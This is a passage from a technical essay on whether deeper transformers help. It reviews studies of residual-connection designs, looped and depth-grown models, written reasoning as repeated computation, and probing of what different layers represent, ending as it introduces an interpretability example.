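Both curves fall and then rise, as Liu and colleagues' formula would predict even if no layer were harmful. They also fit Kaplan's finding fairly well. At 1 billion parameters, the loss varies by less than 0.03 between 12 and 48 layers, and shape has a much larger effect only in the deepest, narrowest models.

The paper compares only two models at 7 billion parameters, one with 32 layers and a loss of 2.298 and one with 64 layers and a loss of 2.417. It gives two sizes for the 64-layer model, 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion parameters, with the same loss, so that model had either about 7% fewer parameters than the 32-layer model or 2% more. Some other entries are impossible. One table lists a 24-layer model with a width of 2,896 and 1.03 billion parameters, but by the formula N ≈ 12 × L × d² its layers alone would have 2.4 billion.

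The best large models also contradict the critical-depth formula. The formula gives 19 and 20 layers for the widths of the best 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, but these models have 40 and 32.

Fahim and Karim also recommend that width grow faster than depth as the computing budget increases, with an exponent 2.8 times as large. But their derivation sets the penalty for excess depth to zero, which leaves a loss that depends only on the total number of parameters and the amount of data. Models of the same size trained on the same data would then have the same loss whatever their shape, so the recommendation doesn't follow. In their own experiments, the best 3-billion-parameter model was 67% deeper than the best 1-billion-parameter model but only 36% wider, although they tried too few shapes to establish a trend.

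Whether GPT-3 is too deep depends on how the best depth changes with width. GPT-3 has an aspect ratio of 128, so it is shallower relative to its width than the best models in both sweeps. If the best depth grows in proportion to width, as Liu and colleagues' exponents imply, GPT-3 isn't too deep. It is far too deep only if the best depth grows as slowly as the logarithm of width. Levine and colleagues' theorem also contains a logarithm, but their experiments put the threshold for a model of GPT-3's width at about 79 layers, not 23.

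### Two other ways to connect layers

Once layers have added their outputs to an ordinary residual stream, a later layer can't retrieve them separately. Two recent designs change this.

Hyper-connections keep several residual streams, usually four. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, describe each layer's work in three operations:

1. It reads a weighted sum of the four streams and computes its output from that.
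2. It mixes the four streams with one another.
3. It adds its output to every stream, with a different weight for each.

The model learns all these weights during training, and they can vary from token to token. A result can therefore stay prominent in one stream while later layers write mainly to the others.

Attention residuals replace the running sum altogether. The model stores the initial encoding of the token and the output of every earlier layer, with the attention and feed-forward parts stored separately. Each new layer then takes a weighted average of them:

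h = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Here v₀ is the encoding, v₁, v₂ and so on are the stored outputs, and the weights α add up to 1. To set the weights, the layer scores each stored vector against a learned query, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. If three stored vectors have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A later layer can therefore give most of the weight to a single recent output, whereas in a deep Pre-LN model that output would be small beside the accumulated stream.

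### Ten designs at the same size

In *DepthBench*, Wang and colleagues tested whether such changes make depth more useful. They trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on 8 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared shapes from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 32 layers with a width of 896, and extended three designs to 70 layers with a width of 640. They also tried several learning rates for each design. The best rate differed between designs but was the same for every shape within a design, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain the effect of shape here, although it might in *The Depth Delusion*.

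| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |

The Pre-LN models got steadily worse as they became deeper and narrower, even though the 32-layer model had 9% more parameters in its layers than the 16-layer one. The other two designs got steadily better. Attention residuals were ahead of Pre-LN by 0.008 nats with 16 layers and by 0.064 with 32. Extra parameters don't explain this, since at 24 layers the new connections add less than 0.3 million to a model of 405 million.

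Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, an aspect ratio of 9.1. To remove the advantage that narrow models get from their smaller token tables, Wang and colleagues ran another series with about 300 million parameters in the layers alone and up to 84 layers. The deeper models still did better, despite having fewer parameters in total. In contrast, LayerNorm Scaling, DeepNorm and KEEL, which are normalization remedies for deep Pre-LN and Post-LN models, all did best at intermediate or shallower depths.

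Wang and colleagues found that the deeper models with the new connections also generally assigned higher probabilities to the reference answers for programming, science and mathematics problems, with the clearest gains in science and mathematics. They didn't measure whether the models could solve the problems, so these gains don't establish that the deeper models had learned new rules. Establishing that requires the separate tests in "Tests of whether networks learn abstract rules".

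The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds, and 0.03 nats is a small difference. But the trend held across model shapes and appeared again in models with 200, 300 and 500 million parameters, so it is much less likely to be due to chance than a difference seen in a single comparison.

### Signs that later layers do more

Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the 32-layer models. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, as Csordás and colleagues had done. They then swapped pairs of layers and measured how much the loss changed. To keep the first few layers from dominating the results, they counted only pairs whose earlier layer lay in the last three-quarters of the network:

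| Design | Pairs where skipping one changes the other's update by over 45% | Pairs where swapping changes the loss by over 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 16% | 46% |

Later layers in the new designs therefore depend more on earlier ones, and their order matters more. This is some evidence of composition, and it fits the idea that averaging comes from the ordinary residual connection rather than from language. The percentages depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

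Removing single layers gave less consistent results. In the model with hyper-connections, removing any one of most of the later layers barely reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, just as in Pre-LN. The model with attention residuals was sensitive to removals over a wider range of layers. A design can therefore benefit from more layers even when removing almost any one of them does little harm.

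### Larger models

Wang and colleagues compared 1.6-billion-parameter models with 28, 40 and 54 layers, trained on 32 billion tokens. Models with full attention residuals again improved with depth, but those with hyper-connections showed no clear improvement. At 500 million parameters, the gradients in the shallowest model with hyper-connections had already exploded during training.

The researchers attribute this to hyper-connections being more sensitive to training settings, which may be right. They used the same learning rate for every design at 1.6 billion parameters without searching for the best one, so the result doesn't show whether hyper-connections benefit from depth at this size. For attention residuals, the evidence that depth helps at a fixed size extends to 1.6 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than leading models.

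### Why the cheaper versions gained less

Developers of large models have adopted modified versions of both designs. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, and developers have trained both at around a trillion parameters. The settings Wang and colleagues took from Kimi K3 are for block attention residuals, which need less memory than the full version. In *DepthBench*, these modified versions performed well overall but gained much less from depth. mHC did best at 24 layers. Block attention residuals reached 2.715 at 20 layers but worsened to 2.730 at 32.

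mHC is meant to prevent the instability that hyper-connections can cause. It restricts how the streams mix, so that every row and every column of the table of mixing weights adds up to 1. Mixing can then neither inflate the streams nor shrink their total. With only two streams, for example, each might keep 90% of itself and take 10% from the other. If the streams start at 1 and 0, one mixing step makes them 0.9 and 0.1, and the next makes them 0.82 and 0.18. The difference between them shrinks by a fifth each time and is down to about a tenth after ten steps.

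Repeated mixing therefore makes earlier results look the same in every stream, which defeats the purpose of having several. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the trained models when they multiplied all the mixing steps together and calculated how many independent streams effectively remained. Out of four, 2.5 to 2.8 remained with hyper-connections and 1.4 to 1.7 with mHC. They suggest that the restriction increases stability but reduces variety, though they didn't test directly whether this causes the weaker gains from depth.

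Block attention residuals save memory by storing fewer vectors. The model divides its layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and lets later layers draw only on the block totals, the original encoding and the running total of the current block. In the trained models, the first few layers gave almost no weight to the running total and repeatedly drew on the original encoding, so they could hardly build on one another. This stretch covered 2 layers in the 16-layer model, 5 in the 24-layer model and 8 in the 32-layer model. Wang and colleagues think it ends once the model has saved its first block. But a block in the 32-layer model is only four layers long, so this can explain at most half of the stretch there.

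Other experiments cast doubt on how much the block version loses. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, trained models with 12, 24 and 36 layers:

| Layers | Parameters | Pre-LN | Block version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 million | 2.944 | 2.908 | 2.907 |
| 24 | 350 million | 2.731 | 2.697 | 2.695 |
| 36 | 770 million | 2.621 | 2.592 | 2.592 |

The block version stays within 0.003 of the full version at every depth. The advantage of both over Pre-LN doesn't grow with depth here, although it did in *DepthBench*. These results suggest that a developer who increases width along with depth loses little by choosing the block version, but they don't test depth at a fixed size, because the deeper models have many more parameters.

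*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports a more negative result. Attention residuals did worse than an ordinary model at 36 layers, with a loss of 3.508 for the full version compared with 3.391. In Luo and colleagues' own version of the method, each layer chooses among earlier running totals, whereas Wang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both describe a method that stores each layer's separate output. Neighbouring running totals are nearly identical, so choosing between them achieves little. When Luo and colleagues used separate outputs instead and added the selected mixture to the normal stream, the loss fell to 3.372.

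They also trained very briefly, using about 330 million tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. *DepthBench* used 8 billion tokens for models less than half that size. The result is therefore a warning about what the method should store, but only weak evidence against attention residuals as others define them.

### What the extra depth costs

Two models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation and memory to run. Most of the arithmetic grows with L × d², which is fixed here, but the work of comparing tokens with one another and the memory needed to keep earlier tokens available both grow with L × d. In *DepthBench*, L × d is 19,456 for the 16-layer model and 44,800 for the 70-layer one, so the deeper model needs 2.3 times as much of this memory. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the 16-layer model needs about 3.0 trillion operations in total and the 70-layer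 model about 4.4 trillion.

The time rose faster than the amount of arithmetic because a long sequence of narrow layers uses less of a chip's capacity, as Zagoruyko and Komodakis had found with image networks. Of the designs Wang and colleagues measured, hyper-connections took the most computing time, and full attention residuals took the most memory because every layer needs access to the outputs of all earlier layers.

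Comparing models at equal running time would therefore favour depth less than comparing them at equal size, but *DepthBench* doesn't compare them at equal running time. Qin and colleagues compared designs by the computation needed to reach a given loss, and estimated that attention residuals are 1.35 times as efficient as the ordinary connection and mHC 1.30 times. This is evidence that the new connections use computation well, but the study compared designs rather than depths, and a developer could get the gain without making a model deeper than usual.

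## Reusing layers and reasoning in text as substitutes for depth

Adding a layer to an ordinary network gives the model one more sequential step of computation and more weights to train. If the gains from stacking layers level off, the extra steps or the extra weights may have stopped helping. Researchers can separate these effects by running the same layers several times, which adds steps without adding weights. They can also let the model write out its reasoning, which adds steps without changing the network.

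### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer sends the residual stream through a block of layers, feeds the result back into the same block, and makes its prediction after the last pass. Its unrolled depth counts every use of a layer, so four layers and three passes give an unrolled depth of 12.

At a width of 1,024, each layer has about 12.6 million weights, so the options compare like this:

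| Design | Weights in the layers | Layers applied to each token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, one pass | 50 million | 4 |
| 4 layers, three passes | 50 million | 12 |
| 12 distinct layers | 151 million | 12 |

The loop needs less memory for weights than the 12-layer stack, but just as much arithmetic. It usually doesn't reduce the memory used to store records of each token. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software stores a separate record for every layer and every pass, so this memory grows with the number of loops.

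Looping suits problems that repeat one operation. For example, merging cup shuffles in pairs uses the same operation every round, so a single set of weights could handle all the rounds.

### Same depth, fewer weights

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with ordinary models that had the same number of weights but ran only once, and with ordinary models that had as many distinct layers as the loop ran in total, counting repeats.

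A model with a single layer, run once, scored 0% at adding 32 three-digit numbers without written steps. A model that looped one layer 12 times scored 99.6%, and one with 12 distinct layers scored 100%. The results were similar on the hop-following task that Sanford and colleagues had studied. With 32 hops, a single layer run once scored 49.0%, one layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six distinct layers scored 99.6%.

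A third task used small systems of equations in which the quantities depend on one another up to four levels deep. One layer applied once scored 24.5%. Applying it twice raised the score to 52.3%, four times to 69.9% and eight times to 73.2%. Eight distinct layers also scored 73.2%, so reusing the weights doesn't explain why the gains shrank.

Language is a harder test because a model also has to store facts. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of general text, starting from an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters:

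| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, one pass | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two passes | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, one pass | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six passes | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping the four-layer model closed about half of the gap to the 24-layer model on perplexity and on questions answered from memory. The looped model closed 77% of the gap on word problems and outperformed the larger model on the simple reasoning tasks.

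Extra depth can't explain why the looped model did better on the simple reasoning tasks, since it and the ordinary model both had an unrolled depth of 24. These tasks give assignments such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, then ask for the value of d. That takes very few steps, and the ordinary 24-layer model has plenty of layers for it. The results therefore don't show that reasoning needs steps while memory needs weights.

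Saunshi and colleagues also trained an ordinary 24-layer model while pushing the weights of successive four-layer blocks to resemble one another. Its perplexity barely changed (7.38), but its score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on the simple reasoning tasks. The model had the same number of layers as the original and took the same compute to run. Repeated structure therefore seems to lead to more general procedures even without additional steps, though they leave open why.

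They also looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy followed

accuracy = α log(D) + β

where D is the unrolled depth and α and β are constants. Under this rule, going from 4 layers to 8 helps as much as going from 24 to 48. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling within the range tested.

### What one more pass is worth

How much does a developer lose by reusing a layer instead of adding a new one? Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to find out. Every model applied 20 layers to each token. The ordinary ones had 20 distinct layers, and the looped ones had two unshared layers at each end and a shared block in the middle, which ran two, four or eight times. They then fitted a formula in which the loss depends on an effective number of parameters:

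N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of weights the model uses once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and r is the number of passes. A repeated layer would be worth as much as a new one if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Running the shared block four times is therefore equivalent to giving it 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times as many weights. The four-pass model stores eight layers but does the computation of 20, and its loss is about what 11 or 12 distinct layers would achieve. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

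Like the plateau in Pre-LN models, this exchange rate depends on the design. Adding hyper-connections between the passes raised φ to 0.65, although the ordinary models in that comparison didn't have them. Computing gradients only for the last few passes, a common shortcut, lowered φ to 0.38.

Unlike Saunshi and colleagues, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on word problems or simple reasoning tasks, even in two larger runs. Their runs may have been too small to show a difference, so whether loops help reasoning more than they help text prediction remains open.

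### Choosing the number of passes at test time

A looped model can also run for longer after training than it usually did during training. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters for this purpose. It has only eight distinct layers:

1. Two opening layers encode the text.
2. A core of four layers combines this encoding with a working state, which begins as random numbers, and produces a new state.
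3. The core runs again on the new state and the same encoding, as often as the user chooses.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction.

With 32 passes, the unrolled depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the researchers varied the number of passes at random around an average of about 32.

Their first two attempts failed. In one, the model's internal state became the same for every token. In the other, the core learned not to use the state it received, so perplexity was the same after one pass as after 32. This depth plateau at a single pass came from training, and different normalization and a lower learning rate removed it.

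To see what the loop contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin model on the same 180 billion tokens with only one pass through the core. The looped model scored 9–10% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the twin about 2%. In their table, the looped model's advantage was 2.2 percentage points on hard science questions and 7.4 on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, although they write that it was especially large on the hard questions and smaller on SciQ. The evidence that loops help reasoning more than recall therefore comes mostly from GSM8K.

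The twin also uses much less computation, since it applies 8 layers to each token instead of 132. The experiment shows that extra passes help when the number of weights is fixed, but it doesn't test whether they are the best use of computation. Training the looped model took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters.

The number of useful passes depended on the question. On the hard science set, accuracy levelled off after about 8 to 12 passes with no worked examples in the prompt, around 20 with one example, and around 32 with 25 to 50 examples. With more material in the prompt, the model apparently had more to process in the later passes.

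Difficulty alone didn't predict how many passes the model used. The model stopped when another pass hardly changed its prediction, and it used an average of 3.5 fewer passes on high-school mathematics than on questions about moral scenarios. A settled prediction can still be wrong, so early stopping doesn't show that the mathematics was easy.

### Larger looped models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both run through their layers four times, which gives unrolled depths of 96 and 192 layers.

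After each pass, a small added component estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If it gives 20% after the first pass and 50% after the second, the chance of stopping by the second pass is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the model would make its prediction after two passes. Easy tokens can therefore use less computation than hard ones.

Zhu and colleagues began with eight passes, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number to four. The published models therefore don't show whether eight well-trained passes would have been better than four.

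| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

These are impressive scores for small models, but the comparison isn't controlled. Ouro's later training included many worked solutions, and the Qwen models learned from different data. Ouro needs less memory for its weights than the Qwen models it matches, but four passes through its 1.4 billion parameters take more arithmetic per token than one pass through 4 billion.

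In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Looping didn't let models store more facts, but it helped them combine the facts they had.

### Why repeated passes are hard to train

*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the kind of instability Zhu and colleagues encountered. When a layer runs four times, training adds the gradients from all four passes into one weight update, which then affects all four passes. If the gradients all point in the same direction, the update can change the output 16 times (4 × 4) as much as it would for a layer used once. Updating four distinct layers would change the output only four times as much.

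Their remedy gives the residual stream more weight relative to each layer's output and starts training with smaller weights inside the layers. They tested it on models the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers), trained on 50 billion tokens:

| Model | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes | 7 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Pre-LN | 2.863 | 2.808 | 2.791 | 2.770 |
| Small, DeepLoop | 2.863 | 2.792 | 2.768 | 2.751 |
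| Medium, Pre-LN | 2.625 | 2.578 | 2.564 | 2.556 |
| Medium, DeepLoop | 2.626 | 2.563 | 2.544 | 2.528 |

The loss was still falling at seven passes, an unrolled depth of 168 layers in the medium model. But the first two extra passes lowered that model's loss by 0.064, and the last two by only 0.016. Average accuracy on eight question-answering tests rose from 50.9% with one pass to 52.9% with three, 53.7% with five and 53.9% with seven. Li and colleagues used only one random seed for these runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

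The table also shows that adding weights can lower loss more than reusing them. The medium model has a loss of 2.63 after one pass, while the small model has a loss of 2.75 after seven. The medium model's layers have about 302 million weights (12 × L × d²) and use each once per token. The small model's layers have 85 million and use each seven times, or 595 million uses per token. A developer with enough memory would therefore do better with the larger ordinary model.

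### Very small models that loop on puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) applies looping to puzzles. It has two blocks of four layers each. The lower block runs twice, then the upper block updates once using the lower block's result, and the cycle repeats. Training computes gradients only through the last cycle.

HRM attracted attention because it did well on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of Chollet's grid puzzles, with only 27 million parameters. Li and colleagues reran it on 400 of the puzzles, and it solved 36.5% when allowed two answers per puzzle. With their rescaling and no other change, it solved 39.75%.

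In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, reported that the hierarchy HRM is named for contributed little to its score. When its researchers replaced the two blocks with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score came close to the original. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its whole answer, mattered much more, particularly during training. So did training on altered copies of the test puzzles' own examples. HRM is therefore good evidence that repeated revision helps, but poor evidence that layered levels of abstraction do.

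In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's hierarchy with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, called the Tiny Recursive Model. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40% in HRM's original paper. On hard Sudoku puzzles, two layers with more repetitions did better than four layers with fewer, which she attributed to the larger network overfitting. These systems train on narrow sets of puzzles, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models.

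### Growing a model during training

A developer can also get some of the repeated structure of a loop while ending up with distinct layers. One method, MIDAS, starts by training a four-layer model. It then copies a block of four layers from the middle, inserts the copy next to the original and continues training, so that the two gradually diverge. It repeats these steps until the model reaches its full depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* introduced a variant, LIDAS, that chooses the layers to copy slightly differently.

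With 1.7 billion parameters, the LIDAS model and an ordinary one had the same loss, 1.96, but the LIDAS model scored higher on maths word problems (18.6% against 13.8%) and simple reasoning tasks (47.3% against 34.8%). Growing a model also made training about 29% faster, because the early stages use fewer layers. After further training on mathematical text, however, the LIDAS model's lead on word problems shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 1.3.

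The grown models used their later layers more than the ordinary model did. A small decoder was trained for each layer to read out an answer at that point. On the variable-assignment task, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more.

Yet swapping whole blocks in the middle did less harm to the grown models than to the ordinary one. If each block built a new level of concepts on the one before, swapping them should have done a lot of harm. The blocks seem to repeat a similar procedure, as one would expect from copies. Better use of later layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a taller hierarchy of concepts.

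### Writing out the steps

Saunshi and colleagues point out that chain of thought is also a loop. The model adds one token to the text, then runs through all its layers again. A 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 64,000 layer operations in sequence.

The gains from reasoning in text can be very large. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of its R1-Zero model on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Training also changed the model's weights, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to longer answers.

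Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length better in *s1*. Whenever a trained reasoning model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait", so that the model kept reasoning. Accuracy on the same contest rose from 50% to 57% with no change to the weights. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers.

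Reasoning in text takes a lot of computation. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one with 32 billion parameters needs about 640 trillion operations to write 10,000 tokens. An answer of ten tokens would need a thousandth of that. The model also has to write the tokens one after another, and the text it must keep in memory grows with every step. Looping layers avoids this growth because it doesn't lengthen the text, an advantage that *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out.

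Looping also lets a model pass more information from its top layer back to its bottom layer. A model that reasons in text can do this only through its choice of the next token, which carries at most 17 bits per step with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, whereas a looped model passes back its whole internal state. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes methods that reason in internal states as not having to put every intermediate step into words. So far, looping hasn't replaced written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of Ouro to write long solutions, and they used these versions for the AIME contests. The larger one solved 64.7% of the 2024 problems on its first attempt, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3 8B.

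Hu and colleagues found that reasoning training left effective depth unchanged, which fits this account. A model that can make thousands of passes doesn't need a longer chain of useful steps within each one. A depth plateau within one pass therefore doesn't limit the total number of steps, provided that the model can express the information needed for the next pass in the tokens it writes.

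## What different layers represent

If each layer builds more abstract concepts from the output of the layer below, the representations in a trained network should become more abstract with each layer. Researchers first looked for this pattern in image networks.

### Edges, parts and textures

One early method, feature visualization, identifies which pixels in an image make a given unit respond strongly. In pictures that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014, units in the upper layers often responded to parts of objects. This fitted the progression from edges to objects that LeCun and colleagues described a year later. But these pictures show what a unit responds to, and the network's final decision may depend on something else.

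Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the decision itself. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and convolutional networks to name the object. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, these shares matched the shape:

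| Viewer | Layers | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 17.2% |

The shallowest network relied on shape most often, and a 152-layer ResNet gave similar results to the others. The networks differ in more than depth, but these results don't suggest that adding layers made them rely more on whole shapes.

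Changing the training data can make a network rely more on shape than on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, which kept the shapes roughly intact but made the textures useless for classification. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on these images followed the shape 81% of the time. The 50-layer architecture was therefore already capable of representing shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet did little to encourage it.

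Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that a network can do well on ImageNet without processing objects as a whole. They altered a ResNet-50 so that it classified each small patch of an image separately and then averaged the results, ignoring where the patches were. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The patch network recognized the tench, a large fish, largely by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. This network also had many layers, so depth doesn't guarantee that a network processes the object as a whole.

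Depth seemed to help somewhat. If a network only adds up evidence from patches, hiding several distant patches at once should do as much damage as hiding each one separately does in total. That was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that they used larger spatial relationships.

Later models came much closer to people in how much they relied on shape. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that vision transformers followed shape more than traditional convolutional networks did. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported the closest match to human vision on this measure at the time in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), and *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) puts their model's shape bias at 87%. Architecture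 and size changed together, so we can't attribute the improvement to depth.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that an image with conflicting clues forces a network to choose between them and doesn't measure how much it relies on each. When they suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, they found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods or architectures considerably reduced this reliance. The older networks were therefore still working from small pieces of an object, but "texture" is a poor name for what they used.

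### Probing language models

Researchers usually study what a language model's layers represent by probing them. To find which layers encode word order, for example, a researcher takes thousands of sentences, swaps two neighbouring words in half of them, and records the model's internal activity at one layer for each sentence. A small classifier, called a probe, then learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart from that activity alone. If it succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. Repeating this at every layer shows how the probe's accuracy changes with depth.

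The main weakness of probing is that a probe picks up anything that correlates with the right answer, even if the model's later layers don't use it. A probe that is too powerful may also learn to compute the property instead of reading it from the layer, so researchers keep probes simple.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) probed five language models with 32 layers each. Information about the surface of a sentence, such as its length, faded through the layers. Accuracy at detecting swapped words, implausible event order or out-of-place words rose to near its peak in the middle of the model and mostly stayed there.

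Cheng and colleagues connected this rise to a change in the geometry of the residual stream. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the states vary locally. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. That factor is 2 along a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. They measured such ratios across thousands of short passages. The models had a width of 4,096, but the intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten. In four of the five models, it peaked between about layer 6 or 7 and layer 20, by which point the peak was mostly over. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23, and the drop in surface information and the rise in accuracy also came later.

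The peak was absent before training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, so it depends on processing meaningful text. Models in which the peak began earlier also predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and prediction error). That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because its 15 points come from only five models.

On these tests, abstraction rises with depth at first, then levels off well before the last layer. But the tests are easy: once a model has detected that two words are in the wrong order, there is nothing more to detect, so the curve has to flatten.

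Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that performance actually declined in later layers. They used each layer's activity as a summary of a text and tested the summaries on 32 tasks, including classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2–16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores slightly exaggerates the middle layers' advantage, but the same pattern appeared in several architectures.

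Skean and colleagues describe compression in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, and Cheng and colleagues describe expansion there, but they measured different things. Skean and colleagues found that the tokens within one text became more alike, while Cheng and colleagues found that the final tokens of many different texts spread out over more dimensions. A model could do both at once by gathering the meaning of a passage and spreading it across all the passage's tokens.

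### Why a peak in the middle need not be a ceiling

A language model takes in tokens and outputs tokens. Many words are split across several tokens, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that twelve models combined these into words mainly in the first 6–30% of their layers. The concept of an elephant is enough to answer many questions about a passage, but the last layer has to produce a specific next token, such as "elephant", "elephants" or "éléphant".

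Measurements across layers fit this account. In Cheng and colleagues' models, it became harder to detect which specific words a sentence contained during the middle phase, and then easier again. In multilingual models, according to research reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the correlation between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined, as expected if the model has to turn a shared concept into a word in one language. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that as models get better at prediction, the layers that describe the input best and the layers that predict best move further apart.

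Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers. Four of them don't predict an image piece by piece, and these improved up to the last layer. The fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, did best in its middle layers. The researchers concluded that the training objective causes this peak. Left-to-right prediction can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, also did best before its final layer.

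The peak in a curve drawn through a single model's layers doesn't show a limit on abstraction. Such a limit would mean that a deeper model reaches no higher peak than a shallower one, so testing for it requires comparing models of different depths.

### From Dallas to Austin

Showing that one layer builds on another requires changing something inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

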